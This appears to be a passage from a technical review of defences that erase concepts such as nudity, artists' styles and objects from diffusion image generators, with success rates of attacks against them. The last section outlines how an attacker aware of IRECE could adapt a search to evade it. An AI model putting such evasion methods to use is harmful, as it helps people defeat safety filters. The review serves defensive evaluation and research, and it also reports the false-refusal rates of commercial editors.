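*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures as well as text during erasure. Its method, TICoE, keeps ESD's objective, which trains the U-Net to move away from the concept, but changes both the encoded text c and the noisy latent z_t that the U-Net receives. The text input c is a random weighted average of many encoded descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", instead of one fixed name. The weights are positive and sum to one, which keeps c among the real descriptions.

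The latent z_t comes from a picture of the concept. Before training, the program generates 200 such pictures with an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, whereas ESD trains on pictures from the model it is erasing the concept from. At each training step, the program picks one of the 200, encodes it and adds noise. A small transformer then processes the latent at three sizes, and the program adds the result back to the latent to help the U-Net distinguish the concept from things that look similar.

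TICoE trains on a noisy picture of the concept paired with text that names it, the combination that RECALL and REFORGE exploit. It doesn't train on such a picture with an empty or harmless prompt. It also trains on latents that the transformer has altered, whereas an uploaded image would reach the U-Net without that change.

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested TICoE only against prompts. When TICoE had erased guns from a model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 2% of the time and P4D 4%, compared with 20% and 47% against ESD. Without TICoE's multi-scale image processing, UnlearnDiffAtk's rate rose to 16%. The processing therefore seems to help against text-only attacks, but its effect on attacks with an image input is unknown.

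Training on pictures can also damage concepts that look like the erased one. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured this by erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, and asking for other sea and freshwater animals. The original model drew a recognizable goldfish in 98.15% of cases. The rate was 96.30% after erasure with TICoE, 75.93% with ESD and 48.15% with Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses reference images.

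*VisualErase* trains on pictures both with and without a prompt. For each picture of the concept, an image editor makes a counterpart that keeps the scene but removes the concept. A Van Gogh landscape, for example, becomes a realistic one. The program adds noise to the original picture's latent and trains the U-Net to predict

e* = [ z_t − sqrt(a_t) · z_ref ] / sqrt(1 − a_t)

where z_ref here is the counterpart's latent. If the U-Net predicts e*, removing the predicted noise leaves the counterpart.

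In the one-number example, if the latent of the original picture contains 0.8 of a parachute and its counterpart contains none, then with a_t = 0.25 and no noise added to this number, the U-Net receives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The target is 0.4 / 0.87 ≈ 0.46, which makes the U-Net treat the whole parachute as noise and remove it. Training applies this target once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. A further loss keeps the model's predictions for the counterparts unchanged.

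In tests of erasing Van Gogh's style, TINA+, a newer version of the inversion attack TINA, succeeded 68% of the time against AdvUnlearn, 46% against STEREO and 0% against VisualErase. CCE succeeded 44% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 0% against VisualErase. VisualErase changed ordinary pictures little, raising FID from 14.0 to 14.7. Across seven attacks, the highest success rate against it was 8% for a celebrity's likeness and 0.1% for nudity. The nudity results aren't comparable with RECALL's because they were judged by a vision-language model rather than NudeNet.

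This is the best evidence so far that training can close the gap left by text-based erasure. But six of the seven attacks used only text, and the seventh, TINA+, used an inverted picture with no prompt. VisualErase's training also covers a noisy picture with a prompt, so it should resist RECALL better than AdvUnlearn does, but none of the seven attacks tests this.

### IRECE: replacing part of the latent with noise

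Weng and colleagues, who created M-ErasureBench, also propose a defence that needs no training. IRECE is a procedure added to an erased model's sampling process:

1. The erased model starts denoising the supplied latent with the user's prompt.
2. At timestep 781, on a scale where 1,000 is almost pure noise, the program gives the current latent and the erased concept's name to the original, unerased model. It enlarges that model's cross-attention maps to a common size and adds them together.
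3. It marks every location where the total is at least 0.4. The result is a mask M, with 1 at the marked locations and 0 elsewhere.
4. It replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise ξ:  z_t ← (1 − M) ⊙ z_t + M ⊙ ξ
5. The erased model completes the picture.

IRECE selects what to destroy using an attention map similar to the one REFORGE uses to select where to restore the concept. By timestep 781, the latent reflects both the supplied image and the prompt, so IRECE can remove a parachute whichever input it came from.

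The table shows how often the erased class appeared before and after adding IRECE, in per cent:

| Inversion model and prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 → 35.1 | 94.9 → 54.5 | 94.4 → 42.2 |
| Original model, empty prompt | 57.3 → 29.0 | 95.2 → 54.7 | 79.0 → 37.9 |
| Original model, concept's name | 39.5 → 32.1 | 34.7 → 25.7 | 28.0 → 21.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "up to 40%", meaning percentage points, but this is the smallest of the three reductions in the first row (57.8, 40.5 and 52.2 points).

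The last row is closer to a split attack, and IRECE lowers the rates there by only 7 to 9 points. The inverted latent had raised the rates for plain prompts by 13 to 16 points, so IRECE removed a little over half of that increase.

Results also varied by object. With UCE and an empty prompt, the rate fell from 95.3% to 26.7% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 82.0% for automobiles, possibly because the erased model fills the gap using the surrounding picture. An empty prompt gives it no instruction to avoid a car, and a road with a car-sized gap may well lead it to generate one.

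Weng and colleagues write that IRECE preserves visual quality, but their evidence is only sample pictures, without a measurement such as FID. In the samples, the area outside the mask stays much the same. They report that acting too early disrupts the composition, while acting too late leaves visible seams and traces of the object. They also report that a lower threshold removes more of the surroundings, and a higher one may miss part of the object.

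Image-to-image generation can also start too late for IRECE, which acts at timestep 781 in its published setting. At the noise levels that Meng and colleagues recommended, 0.3 to 0.6, generation would start at roughly timestep 300 to 600, and IRECE would do nothing. Weng and colleagues tested inverted latents, which start from the highest noise level and therefore pass through timestep 781. For many ordinary uploads, a service would have to apply IRECE at a later step, with a greater risk of seams and incomplete removal.

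IRECE also needs the name of each erased concept and, according to the main text, a copy of the unerased model. It is practical for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but makes little sense for a downloadable model, because the developer would have to release the unerased weights too and a user could switch IRECE off.

The unerased copy may not be necessary. The algorithm in the paper's appendix takes attention maps from the erased model when the attacker has white-box access, and from the original model otherwise. For UCE with an empty prompt, the two versions left almost the same reproduction rate, 54.5% and 54.7%. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the erased model's attention maps worked about as well as the original's in that case.

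### Moderating the image and the prompt as a pair

A moderator outside the generator can check the uploaded image and the prompt together. Ye and colleagues tested guardrails on harmful requests split between an image and a prompt. A guardrail that inferred the user's intention from both inputs rejected 65.0% of these requests, while one that judged only text, including any text it could read in the image, rejected 4.1%.

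A moderator can raise its rejection rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so its rate of false refusals matters as much as its rejection rate. In the benchmark of commercial editors by Yang, Wu and colleagues, Google's editor refused 14.0% of harmless edits and OpenAI's refused 11.5%. The harmless edits included adjusting the brightness of a safe picture and hiding or blurring the harmful part of an unsafe one.

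Requests to hide harmful content account for about half of the false refusals by Google's editor and nearly 60% of those by OpenAI's. When the picture was unsafe, Google's editor refused 20.2% of these requests and OpenAI's refused 20.5%, only two to four percentage points below their refusal rates for neutral edits. An editor that considered the picture and the instruction together should accept far more of the edits that make a picture safer.

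A moderator that receives both inputs may still combine them incorrectly. Yang, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to score every image and instruction as a pair. On average, the service rated unsafe pictures as slightly more harmful when the instruction was to hide the harmful content (0.219) than when it was neutral (0.195).

Harmless pictures in the benchmark came from the same categories as the harmful ones, such as violence, which makes mistakes more likely. Google's editor had a false-refusal rate of 14.0% on these pictures and 3.6% on a set of 200 more ordinary ones. Even at 3.6%, a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful would turn away about 36 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

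To catch an attack on an erased model, the moderator would also have to recognize the concept in an altered picture. RECALL's images start as three-quarters noise, and REFORGE's start as rough paintings. The prompt may name the concept openly, which makes detection easier, but refusing every such prompt would block harmless edits.

### Checking or repairing the output

As a second layer, an output checker can catch failures of both erasure and input moderation. The drawback is again false alarms. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety filters and nudity detectors had false-positive rates as high as 99%. That figure is extreme, but it shows why a service can't judge a checker only by how many harmful pictures it stops.

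Some newer systems repair the image instead of withholding it. *Disciplined Diffusion* locates harmful regions in the image and edits only those. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to edit the finished image. Its false-refusal rate was 0% to 0.35%, compared with 16.75% to 29.32% for LatentGuard, a prompt filter.

This comparison somewhat favours SafeEditor, which repairs pictures and so has little reason to refuse them. Its mistakes are more likely to be unwanted changes. *SafeEditor* reports that its edited pictures look very similar to the originals and match their prompts almost as well. An edit could remove a parachute by filling in the sky behind it, but removing Van Gogh's brushwork could mean repainting the whole picture.

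### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack wasn't designed for it. If the defence changes the model's weights, an attack that computes gradients through those weights already accounts for the change. IRECE instead adds a separate step during sampling. Weng and colleagues inverted images without that step and added it only when generating the output, so the inversion did not account for it.

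| Defence | Image attack in the main tests | Did any attack search use the defended model? | Evidence about harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | None | Yes, for prompts | Pictures from ordinary captions |
| TICoE | None | Yes, for prompts | Pictures from captions and of similar objects |
| VisualErase | Inverted picture, no prompt | Yes | Pictures from ordinary captions |
| IRECE | Inverted picture, with and without a prompt | No, only the erased model without IRECE | Sample pictures |

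An attacker who knew about IRECE could include the noise replacement in the objective and search for an image whose important parts fall outside the mask. The fresh noise and the sharp threshold would make the search harder, but the attacker could average over noise samples and replace the threshold with a smooth approximation. The published reductions therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The moderation benchmark by Yang, Wu and colleagues used ordinary edit requests and involved no attacker.

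The evidence about harmless use has a similar gap, because pictures generated from captions start from random noise and can't show whether a defence spoils an uploaded photograph. VisualErase might turn a museum's photograph of a Van Gogh into a realistic landscape when an employee only wanted it brighter. IRECE might replace a bird with noise because its attention map for "airplane" is strong there. Weng and colleagues report no test on pictures without the erased concept.

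A useful editing test would include uploads that lack the erased concept, uploads that contain something similar, and uploads that contain the concept but come with a request for an unrelated change. In the first two groups, any change the user didn't request is damage. In the third, as with copied images in an audit, the right result depends on what the developer has promised.
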